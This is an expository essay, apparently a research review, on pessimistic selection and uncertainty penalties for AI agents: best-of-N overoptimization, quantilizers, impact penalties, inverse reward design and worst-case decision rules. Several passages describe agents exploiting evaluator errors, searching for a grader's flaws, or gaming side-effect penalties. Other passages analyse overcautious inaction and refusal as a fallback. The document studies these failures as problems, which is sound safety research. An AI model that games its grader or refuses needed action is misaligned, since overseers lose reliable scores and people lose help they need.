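In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and an evaluator picks one, so researchers can control search pressure by changing N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a large N can lead to bad choices even if the evaluator is accurate on nearly everything the model writes. For example, suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score. With N = 100, the sample includes such an answer about 1% of the time. With N = 10,000, it includes at least one 63% of the time, and with N = 100,000,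 almost always.

Their analysis uses ε², the evaluator's average squared error on the model's ordinary answers, and C, which measures how well those answers cover the behavior of a good policy. (This C averages the coverage ratio that Jiang and Xie maximize.) If rewards lie between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of the good policy by at most roughly

C/N + √(N × ε²)

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks as N grows because the model is more likely to write a good answer. The second grows because best-of-N can return an answer up to N times as often as the model would write it, which multiplies the evaluator's average squared error by up to N.

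Huang and colleagues also show that the loss described by the second term can actually occur. For any sufficiently large N, there are tasks on which best-of-N loses at least about √(N × ε²), even when the model covers good answers well. Even with the best choice of N, the loss can be about ε^(2/3). At ε = 0.01 that is about 0.05, whereas the best achievable guarantee is a loss of about 0.01 when coverage is good.

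Their pessimistic alternative works in two stages. It first draws N answers and uses their scores to find a cutoff, λ, such that

average of max(0, score − λ) = β

where the designers choose β. It then draws answers again, accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ, and returns the first answer it accepts. A smaller β raises the cutoff and makes the method greedier.

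Suppose that of 100 answers, 90 score 0.4, nine score 0.8 and one scores 1. With β at 0.02, the cutoff is 0.62. The sampler returns the top answer 19% of the time and one of the answers scoring 0.8 the other 81%, whereas plain best-of-N always returns the top one. If the proportions stay the same, drawing more answers doesn't change these percentages. The top answer is at most 19 times as likely as under the original model, so an exploit that the model writes once in 10,000 answers can't become common.

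The method is pessimistic about the whole distribution of answers, since it doesn't estimate the uncertainty of any particular answer. It maximizes the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence, a measure of drift that rises steeply when some answers become many times more common. Its loss is guaranteed to be at most about √(C × ε²), and no method can improve on that guarantee by more than a constant factor. Accuracy can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level.

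The guarantee assumes bounded rewards, a small average error on the prompt in question, and enough samples. The designers must also set β according to C and ε, whose values they seldom know. A small average error is the strongest of these assumptions. If the evaluator badly overrates a kind of answer that the model gives 30% of the time, ε² is large and the guarantee is weak.

In experiments with up to 8,192 answers per question, pessimism evidently prevented most of the harm from a poor evaluator but added little to a good one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, plain best-of-N with the weakest evaluator was 5.6% less accurate than the model's unselected answers. The pessimistic sampler was 0.9% more accurate than those answers, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest evaluator, plain best-of-N gained 13.1% and the pessimistic sampler 12.4%. Many of the differences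 on other tasks were also too small to be significant, even though the researchers used the β that worked best.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply an uncertainty penalty to each answer instead. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on a language model's ordinary answers. A large error on a new answer suggests the answer is unfamiliar, so they subtract a multiple of the squared error from its score. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same kind of error to reward agents for exploring unfamiliar situations.

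The researchers used a small Llama model to write up to 512 answers and trained the penalty only on GSM8K questions. They then tested it on new GSM8K questions, on the harder mathematics of MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks that are mostly not mathematical. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, followed by the percentage at N = 512:

| Benchmark | Evaluator alone | Penalty alone | Evaluator minus penalty |
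|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from a large N on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard, and reduced it slightly on MATH-500. Yu and colleagues say that accuracy on GSM8K rose steadily with N when they combined the evaluator with the penalty, but their figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

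The penalty alone did better than the combination on both other benchmarks. An agent that uses only the penalty ignores the evaluator's score and picks the most familiar-looking answer. The margin at the peak was within the error bars on MATH-500 but large on BigBench-Hard, where the evaluator's scores were so misleading that giving them any weight made the choice worse. A penalty strong enough for the questions it was trained on was therefore too weak for questions on which the evaluator was less reliable, even with the same N.

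The size of the penalty also mattered on GSM8K. At N = 512, accuracy was 71.2% without a penalty, 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2, and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. Some of the gain may have come from formatting, because Yu and colleagues observe that the penalty filters out answers that ignore the instruction to give the final answer in a particular form. Making the second network better at reproducing features didn't help, apparently because it then reproduced the features of unfamiliar answers too.

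Yu and colleagues also analyze a simplified model in which the penalty doesn't have to grow with N. Suppose two numbers, a and b, describe each answer. Among ordinary answers, a varies but b is always zero. The true value is a, but the evaluator scores the answer as a + 3b. With a penalty of 3|b|, the pessimistic score equals a when b is positive and is lower than a when b is negative. It never exceeds the true value, so no amount of search can find an answer whose pessimistic score is too high. A multiple of the spread has to grow because it covers only typical errors, whereas this penalty covers the largest possible error for each answer.

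This result rests on assumptions very favorable to pessimism. The evaluator is exactly right about the familiar feature, and the unfamiliar one has no effect on true value, so premise 1 holds perfectly. The model also doesn't explain the drop in accuracy in the experiments, because plain best-of-N in the model keeps improving as N grows, though more slowly than the pessimist.

### Why planning is a harder test

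In these experiments, the language model writes its answers without using the evaluator's scores, and the evaluator only chooses among them. With N = 512, no answer can become more than 512 times as likely as before, or about 6.2 nats of drift. An agent that plans can use the scores to decide where to look next, and may reach options that the model would almost never propose.

Kwa and colleagues used a directed search to look for high-reward strings. The language model would write the best string they found about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts, so best-of-N sampling would never find it. The search reached it in at most 1,000 rounds of small changes. The string was a weak exploit, with a reward only about 2 points above average, but the result shows that sampling reveals little about what directed search can find.

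When an agent uses scores to choose what to try next, the number of options it has tried also becomes a less reliable measure of search pressure. If it finds a plan that its evaluator overrates by 8 and then tries a thousand variations, most of them may inherit the error. Their errors would then average about 8, while a penalty of √(2 log K) spreads assumes an average of zero. Afrin and Shihab prove that their limits on overrating hold for this kind of search only if earlier results never make a large error more likely in the next option. An agent that builds on its highest-scoring plans seems likely to violate that condition.

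Best-of-N experiments on school mathematics also leave out much of what makes planning dangerous, because an answer to a math problem can't change the evaluator or gain control of a computer. The results are good evidence that a penalty can work against a few hundred or a few thousand random proposals, but weak evidence that it can work against an agent looking for its flaws.

### Limiting the search instead of correcting the scores

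A quantilizer avoids much of this problem because it never looks for the highest score. It picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a careful employee might take. MIRI gives a simple bound on how much it can overrate its choice. If the average overestimate across the trusted distribution is at most c, then

average overestimate of the chosen action ≤ c / f

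In the worst case, all of the overestimates fall within the top fraction, where they are 1/f times as concentrated.

Suppose the trusted employee takes the familiar option 90% of the time and otherwise picks an unfamiliar one at random. Suppose also that the familiar option's estimate of 10 is exact. The unfamiliar options' upward errors average 1.6, so c is 0.16. With f at 10%, the bound is 1.6. The quantilizer then picks an unfamiliar option about 11% of the time and gets 9.5 on average. This average is the same with a hundred unfamiliar options or 10,000, because adding more doesn't change how often the employee would try one.

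But the result depends heavily on f. At 2%, the quantilizer picks an unfamiliar option 53% of the time, and at 1% it always does, because unfamiliar options with estimates above 10 fill the top fraction. The bound at 1% is 16, which is too loose to be useful. MIRI warns that lowering f may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. Designers can instead choose an acceptable average overestimate r and set f to c/r, but they still need to know c and find a distribution they can trust.

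The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe. If the trusted employee would cause a catastrophe in one of every million decisions, a quantilizer with f at 1% would cause one in at most one of every 10,000. That may be acceptable for a single decision, but over 10,000 independent decisions the chance of at least one catastrophe could reach 63%.

A quantilizer can make an action up to 1/f times as likely, and plain best-of-N can make it up to N times as likely, so best-of-N resembles a quantilizer whose f shrinks as N grows. Huang and colleagues' sampler also caps this increase, and its cap doesn't rise with N. None of these limits requires the agent to know which of its scores are wrong.

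A quantilizer could also rank actions by their pessimistic scores. In the example with f at 1%, a penalty of twice the spread would reduce the chance of picking an unfamiliar option from 100% to about 3%. The same penalty fails almost every time when the agent maximizes over 10,000 options. Combining quantilization with pessimism seems better than using either alone, at least where designers have a distribution they trust.

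### Whether an agent should maximize a grader's output

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes the more basic objection that designers shouldn't build agents whose goal is to get high evaluations from a grader, meaning any procedure that scores their plans. A plan that fools the grader serves such an agent as well as a good plan does, so the agent has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes. Turner would prefer an agent that directly values what its designers want. An agent that values diamonds, for example, still has to evaluate plans, but a plan that only appears to produce diamonds doesn't help it reach its goal.

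Shah, who questioned whether Cohen's agent would be useful, thinks it is unclear which design is better. He argues that an agent that directly values diamonds can run into similar trouble. Such an agent might be able to save energy by allowing some impurities. With enough factories, even a 0.001% saving is large, so the agent has reason to consider how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. In searching for efficiency, it then tests the limits of its own concept of a diamond, much as an agent searching for high evaluations tests its grader.

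A defender of Turner's position replied that the diamond-maker would treat this uncertainty as a threat to its goal. It could look for savings that didn't raise the question, or accept a purity of 99.9% only after making sure it wouldn't lower the standard again later. An agent that wanted high evaluations, by contrast, would study how the grader predicts outcomes to exploit the grader's errors. This difference is real, but it concerns only mistakes that the agent would recognize as mistakes. An agent whose concept of a diamond differs from ours has no reason to correct it.

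Shah makes a related point about people and AI systems taken together. Designers have to make either the grader or the instilled values match what people want, and a capable agent will tend to find plans that exploit any mismatch. Turner's defender answers that an agent with slightly wrong values has no incentive to make them worse. That is true, but extremal Goodhart doesn't require such an incentive. An agent can pursue a slightly wrong goal and still reach outcomes where that goal differs greatly from human interests.

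Adding an uncertainty penalty doesn't resolve Turner's objection in principle. The pessimistic score is still a grader's output, and the agent benefits from any plan that gets a high estimate and a low penalty, even if both are wrong. In the same debate, Turner's defender points out that a grader is safe from its agent only if it rates some plan that strengthens the grader above every plan that tricks it. If the penalty were at least as large as the error in the estimate for every possible plan, tricks would at least never score above their true value, so a good, well-documented plan could beat them. A penalty that is too small for one plan in a billion doesn't give this protection once the agent can compare many billions of plans.

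An agent of the kind Turner prefers would have its own reason to discount unreliable predictions, because doing so helps its plans succeed. It might therefore keep a penalty for uncertainty about facts even if it could remove the penalty. It would have no similar reason to keep a penalty for the possibility that its values are wrong, unless its designers had made respecting that possibility one of its values.

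The amount of search matters for this agent too. Turner's defender compares its mistakes to the small errors a person makes when choosing among the first two or three plans that come to mind. With three unfamiliar options in the worked example, the highest estimate averages only 8.4, and even a plain maximizer picks the familiar option in about 70% of draws. A diamond-maker that compared a billion plans would lose the advantage of having few options, and would need a penalty or limit on its search even if it had no wish to fool itself.

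## When inaction or familiar behavior is unsafe

A large enough penalty can make an agent reject every unfamiliar plan, but rejecting a bad plan helps only if the fallback is better (premise 4). The agent may fall back on doing nothing, repeating something familiar or asking a mentor, and each of these can cause harm in ordinary circumstances.

### Doing nothing while the world moves on

A robot vacuum cleaner that stops in the middle of the floor is usually safe, but a car whose driver stops steering on a bend is not. Researchers ran into this difference when they designed impact penalties, which discourage an agent from causing side effects. An impact penalty depends on how much the agent changes the world, rather than on how unsure it is, but it also needs a harmless default for comparison:

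total reward = task reward − weight × difference from the baseline

where the baseline is the state the world would be in under the default. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, consider a baseline in which the agent does nothing for one step. On a winding road, that baseline is a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes nothing worse than it would be after a crash, so the agent can spill it without a penalty.

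Other definitions of doing nothing cause different problems. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. When the baseline for measuring change was the starting state, two of the three penalties tested led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because letting the person eat it would have been an irreversible change. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone.

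In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. If side effects are measured against what would have happened without the agent, the intact vase counts as a side effect, because it would otherwise have broken. With several versions of the side-effect penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that even a baseline of never having acted can be unsafe, for example if the agent takes over a moving car from a human. They call designing safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. Experts can sometimes write a default policy that they know to be safe, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better default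 for the car, but add that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduces a test environment for side effects, warns that comparing each action with one step of inaction may make agents passive when safety requires them to act.

A pessimistic agent doesn't have to treat inaction as safe. Suppose the worst case for steering round a wet bend is −20, while letting go of the wheel is worth −100 under every model the agent considers. An agent that scores inaction like any other option will steer. But if its designers programmed it to do nothing whenever a plan's worst case falls below −10, it will let go of the wheel. Inaction is most dangerous as a built-in response that the agent never evaluates. It is also dangerous if the agent's models leave out what happens when it stops acting.

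### The unknown lava tile

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known example in which avoidance works. An engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't score it sensibly. The robot then reaches a place where the shortest route crosses lava.

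Their robot treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she was more likely to write a given reward function if that function led to good behavior in the places she had in mind:

probability of the written reward ∝ e^(b × true value of the behavior it produces in training)

where b measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The true value is a weighted sum over terrain types, and lava contributes its weight times zero, because the training map contains none. Alice's reward function is therefore equally likely whatever the true weight on lava, and the robot stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

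Suppose the robot's estimates of the value of stepping on lava range from −10 to 10. Reaching the target adds 20 and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and the detour takes eight.

| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 16 | 12 |
| Worst case | 6 | 12 |

A robot that maximizes expected value takes the direct route through the lava. Rohin Shah notes in his comment on Cohen's forum post that uncertainty alone doesn't protect the robot, because the expected value of the lava is still zero. Planning for the worst case makes the robot take the detour.

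In the experiments, lava covered about 5% of the test maps. Robots that planned for the worst case stepped on it less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when no sensor identified lava as a separate type of terrain. The task was much harder for all the robots when a classifier first sorted every tile into grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that their robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones.

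### When the only exit crosses the tile

The lava example works because a safe detour exists. Now suppose the robot is leading someone out of a burning building, and the only exit crosses a red floor it has never seen. The floor is just painted red, so crossing it is harmless. Staying is worth −50 whatever the floor is made of.

If the robot thinks crossing could be worth anything from −10 to 10, it assumes the worst case of −10 and leads the person out. If it considers values down to −100, it stays in the fire. The robot has no evidence about the red floor in either case, so its choice depends entirely on the worst value its designers happened to include. Widening the range to make the robot more cautious about the floor also makes it more likely to stay in the fire.

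Worst-case planning can make this worse because its choices depend on a reference point that the designers have to set. Adding the same amount to the features of every option never changes which option has the highest average value, but it can change which has the best worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the designers shift the features so that one option's are all zero, that option's value is zero under every hypothesis. The robot then picks it unless another option beats it under every hypothesis, so the reference point determines what the robot does when it is very unsure.

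One reference point they tested gives the starting state a value of zero under every hypothesis, so a very unsure robot tries to stay where it is. In the burning building, this makes staying seem harmless if the robot's features describe only the floor. Another compares each plan with the robot's behavior on the training map, so an unsure robot tries to behave as it did there. The second did best in their tests. They suspect this was because the test maps, unlike the burning building, usually still had a route like those in training.

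Worst-case planning can also fail to use weak clues when every option is unfamiliar. Suppose the building has two exits, one across a red floor and one across a blue floor. The robot draws 100 possible values for each floor from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and judges each floor by its worst draw. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot also uses the worst of a random sample.) Even with identical evidence about both floors, their worst draws will typically differ by about 5 by chance, which can outweigh a weak clue about which floor is better.

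Now suppose footprints on the blue floor raise all its possible values by 2. The robot will still choose the red floor in more than a third of cases, because chance differences between the worst draws often outweigh this increase. An agent that compared the averages of the two distributions would choose the blue floor every time. A larger sample lowers the worst draws but removes little of this randomness. A fixed set of hypotheses would remove it, but the ranking could then depend on whichever odd hypothesis was in the set, such as Cohen's about ferries on Tuesdays.

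### What agents learned from wrong rewards

Familiar behavior is often a better fallback than inaction. For example, a driver's past behavior on bends includes steering. The most striking evidence for this fallback comes from *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. The agents learned from fixed records with false rewards, which were zero, negated, or random numbers between 0 and 1.

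One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward as fast as possible without falling. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often did better than the policies that produced the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

In effect, pessimism makes these agents maximize the recorded reward while staying within the data in the long run. In the hopping records, an episode ended when the robot fell, so the long recordings showed robots that stayed up. Before training on the wrong rewards, the researchers also removed the transitions that ended in a fall, so that falling led outside the data.

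This can outweigh a false reward. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and a pessimistic agent scores every step outside its data as −1.

| Recorded reward per step | Stay up for 1,000 steps | Fall after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −900 |
| −0.5 | −500 | −950 |

The agent prefers to stay upright under both rewards, even though the second penalizes it for every step it hops. Merely copying the recorded actions doesn't give the same protection, because an action that is common in the data can still lead to a fall later.

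The protection depends on how the data were collected. In a running task where the robot couldn't fall, every recording lasted 1,000 steps, so staying within the data no longer favored good behavior. Agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policies that produced the data. On one dataset for this task, which mixed poor runs with excellent ones, performance fell as the rewards became more misleading. Wrong rewards also did more damage in hopping and walking tasks when the data came from many different policies, because agents could stay within those data in many ways.

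This reverses the usual advice to collect data as varied as possible. Varied data help an agent with the right reward find a better policy, but if the reward is wrong, they also make more bad policies look familiar. For safety, designers may do better with a narrow record of good behavior. The researchers tested this on safety tasks by deleting every transition that had incurred a safety cost and training ordinary pessimistic agents on the rest. On most tasks, the agents incurred little cost and performed about as well as the best specialized methods. They did worse on tasks that involved moving in a circle, where the specialized methods also struggled.

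The study's safety theorem requires that the data cover only safe situations and that some safe policy be able to stay within them. The second condition is premise 4 applied to an agent that falls back on familiar behavior. A driving record that ends at the edge of a cliff doesn't meet it, even if every recorded moment was safe.

### Harmful precedents and changed circumstances

The researchers also warn that data can be biased against what people want, in which case even the correct reward may not lead to good behavior. Suppose a factory has dumped all its waste in a river for 20 years. Its software agent correctly estimates that dumping is worth 2 and treatment 6. Because the factory has never tried treatment, the penalty is 5 for treatment and almost zero for dumping. That leaves treatment at 1 and dumping at about 2, so the agent recommends the harmful option even though its reward is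 correct.

A precedent can also be good when people set it but become dangerous later, as Cohen and Hutter point out. Suppose a delivery robot has crossed a bridge every day for ten years, and a flood weakens the bridge overnight. If the penalty for crossing shrinks with each past crossing, it will be at its smallest the next morning, even though the bridge is about to collapse.

Designers could make the agent give less weight to old evidence. If each record loses half its weight every 30 days, ten years of daily crossings provide only about as much information as 87 fresh ones, and the error spread for the bridge would be more than six times as large. This helps with gradual changes, such as rust, but it also makes the agent less sure of everything it does routinely. The bridge would still look well tested on the morning after the flood. The agent needs to recognize that the flood matters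 to bridges, which it can't learn from a count of past crossings.

### Asking someone who cannot help

Asking a mentor is the most flexible fallback, because a person can notice a fire or a flood. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer about uncertain rewards will be important for their approach. Alice, the designer in their example, could easily answer a question about lava, which is new to the robot but not to her. She would find it much harder to answer a question about something new to both of them.

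An agent that defers only when it is unsure also sends its mentor an unrepresentative set of cases. Suppose a mentor makes the right choice in 99% of routine situations and 60% of strange ones. If the agent handles the routine situations itself, the mentor will be right only 60% of the time when the agent asks. Testing the mentor on routine situations would greatly overestimate its accuracy on the cases it receives.

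Cohen and Hutter's agent can hand over to its mentor at any step, but the theory doesn't include the time the mentor needs to decide. If a person takes five seconds to look up and understand the situation, a car moving at 30 meters per second travels 150 meters in that time. Those may be the most dangerous 150 meters of the trip if the agent handed over because it couldn't interpret the road ahead. The mentor may also be asleep or answering the same question from a thousand copies of the agent.

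Even a prompt and competent mentor may be handed a situation with no good options. A cautious surgeon might never begin a certain operation, but would be in serious trouble if a robot opened the patient and then asked what to do next. The mentor's record of avoiding such situations is not evidence that the mentor can get out of them. This weakens Cohen and Hutter's case for relying on a mentor who is merely unlikely to get into trouble.

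### The older dispute over worst-case rules

Philosophers and economists debated the same weakness long before anyone proposed pessimistic AI. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi attacks maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. His example is a choice between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin recommends the New York job however unlikely a crash is, and Harsanyi considers this absurd.

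Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of maximin avoids Harsanyi's conclusion if the set of probabilities is reasonable. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 100 more than the New York job, dying is worth −1,000,000, and the chance of a fatal crash is at most one in a million. In the worst case, the risk of a crash lowers the expected value of the Chicago job by about 1, so the agent takes the flight. If the agent must also consider a model in which this plane will certainly crash, it stays in New York. Harsanyi's objection therefore applies to a pessimist with an extreme β, but often not to a mild one.

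Harsanyi was criticizing the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for arranging society to benefit its worst-off members as much as possible. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) replied that this criterion of fairness is very different from the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, and gave reasons for the criterion that don't depend on the rule. He had already argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the rule is most suitable when people can't reliably estimate the probabilities, care little about gaining more than the rule guarantees them, and could suffer unacceptable outcomes if they chose anything else.

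These conditions explain why the detour in the lava example is sensible and letting go of the wheel is not. The detour guarantees that the robot achieves almost all of its goal, while the direct route might destroy the robot. Letting go of the wheel guarantees no outcome worth having. Rawls's conditions therefore include a version of premise 4, because maximin is attractive only if the minimum it guarantees is good enough.

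The precautionary principle holds that people should avoid a possibly harmful activity until someone has shown it to be safe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) makes the broader objection that the strong version of this principle gives no guidance, because every course of action, including inaction, carries some risk. In one of his examples, approving a new drug quickly may expose patients to side effects, but delaying it may leave them without a cure.

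Sunstein argues that the principle appeals to people because they look at only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to believe that nature is harmless if left alone. Designers who make inaction the default for an AI system may be making the second mistake. Sunstein doesn't object to precautions in general, and thinks it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of disaster.

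Strictly speaking, his objection applies to a rule that forbids risky options. An agent that ranks options by their worst case can always choose one, unless the worst cases are tied. But a sufficiently pessimistic agent will face such ties, because it can imagine a disaster after any action. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested a narrower principle, which applies maximin only where Rawls's conditions hold and the feared outcomes are realistic. Excluding disasters that are merely conceivable would break many of the ties. For an AI agent, however, someone must still decide which disasters are realistic, and an agent that misunderstands an unfamiliar situation may get this wrong.

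### When caution prevents learning

Inaction can also perpetuate itself. *The Learning Trap*, an essay posted by dan.pandori in July 2026, illustrates this with a simulation. It addresses a dispute over whether altruists can compare the long-run effects of their actions. The poster disclosed that an AI model wrote the whole essay and its code, and reports having reproduced the results.

The simulated agents chose among ten projects, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth zero. One agent tried a project only if its worst-case estimate of the project's value was above zero. This estimate started at −1.5 for every project, so the agent took the safe option, gathered no data and never tried a project in 300 runs of 500 steps. Another agent had the same beliefs but picked at random among the options it couldn't rule out. It earned about 670 on average, as much as an ordinary Bayesian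 agent.

The cautious agent's result follows from the rules, so the 300 runs add little evidence. The comparison also favors experimenting because every harmful project does limited damage and the agent can stop at any time. If one project killed everyone the first time it was tried, the agent that chose at random might well have picked it.

In the essay's second model, an agent evaluates the whole policy of trying a new option once and then deciding whether to continue. The familiar option earns 1 per step. The new one earns 2 per step if it is good, but loses 50 once if it is bad, after which the agent returns to the familiar option. Trying the new option is better on average if the chance that it is good exceeds about 34% with 100 steps left, or about 9% with 500. A pessimist who puts the chance at 15% or more would therefore try it in the longer case. Anthony DiGiovanni, whose argument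 the essay criticizes, replied that the number of remaining steps is itself unknown, and that he had never claimed people should default to inaction.

Cohen and Hutter's agent escapes the trap because its mentor sometimes acts for it and so produces new data. This makes the mentor responsible for the dangerous experiments as well as the difficult decisions.

### When excess pessimism fails gracefully

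Cohen claims in *Safety cases for Pessimism* that excess pessimism fails gracefully. This is true of an agent that writes reports or proposes experiments, because people can ignore it and carry on as before, and of a robot that refuses to start a task nobody urgently needs. It is not true of an agent controlling a ventilator or a car halfway round a bend, where inaction can be dangerous.

Inaction that was once safe can also become unsafe. Suppose a city uses an agent to advise the engineers who run its power grid. If the agent stops giving advice, the engineers can manage without it. Ten years later, the agent runs the grid and most of the engineers have gone. The same refusal to act could now cause a blackout, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

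An agent can fail more gracefully if it considers its fallback before acting. A careful driver slows down before a blind bend so that stopping remains possible. Krakovna and colleagues cite methods that require an agent to stay in situations from which it can still reach a known safe region. Under these methods, the robot surgeon would refuse to make the first cut unless it could finish the operation or hand it over safely. Designers must be able to specify the safe region, which is easier for a car than for a power grid. The methods may also forbid tasks with a dangerous middle stage, including some that people badly need.

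### Pessimism about chosen questions

Cohen's other reply is to confine pessimism to selected questions, such as whether the agent is lying. This keeps the ferry hypothesis from paralyzing the agent, but it also narrows the range of risks the agent treats with special care. Sunstein criticizes human regulators for the same narrowness.

Suppose a car is pessimistic only about whether an object on the road is a child. It sees something that is almost certainly a plastic bag but has a one in a thousand chance of being a child. Hitting a child counts as −1,000. Braking hard has a 2% chance of causing a collision that counts as −100.

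| | Keep driving | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | −1 | −2 |
| Value if the agent assumes a child | −1,000 | −2 |

The pessimistic car brakes, even though braking does twice as much harm on average as driving on. Designers could make it pessimistic about collisions too, but then it would have to compare the worst cases of both options again. If the car can slow down gently, that might avoid both risks, and confined pessimism should lead the car to choose it.

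Pessimism therefore works best when the cautious answer to the chosen question is safe in every other respect. An agent that is unsure whether a statement is true can usually say it doesn't know. But if a nurse asks whether a dose is lethal and the agent has good but incomplete evidence that it is, saying only "I don't know" could lead to a patient's death. Pessimism about tampering with the reward system is easier to justify, because leaving that system alone is rarely dangerous. When the question is whether a patient will survive surgery, pessimism doesn't provide a safe answer, because the patient may also die without the operation.
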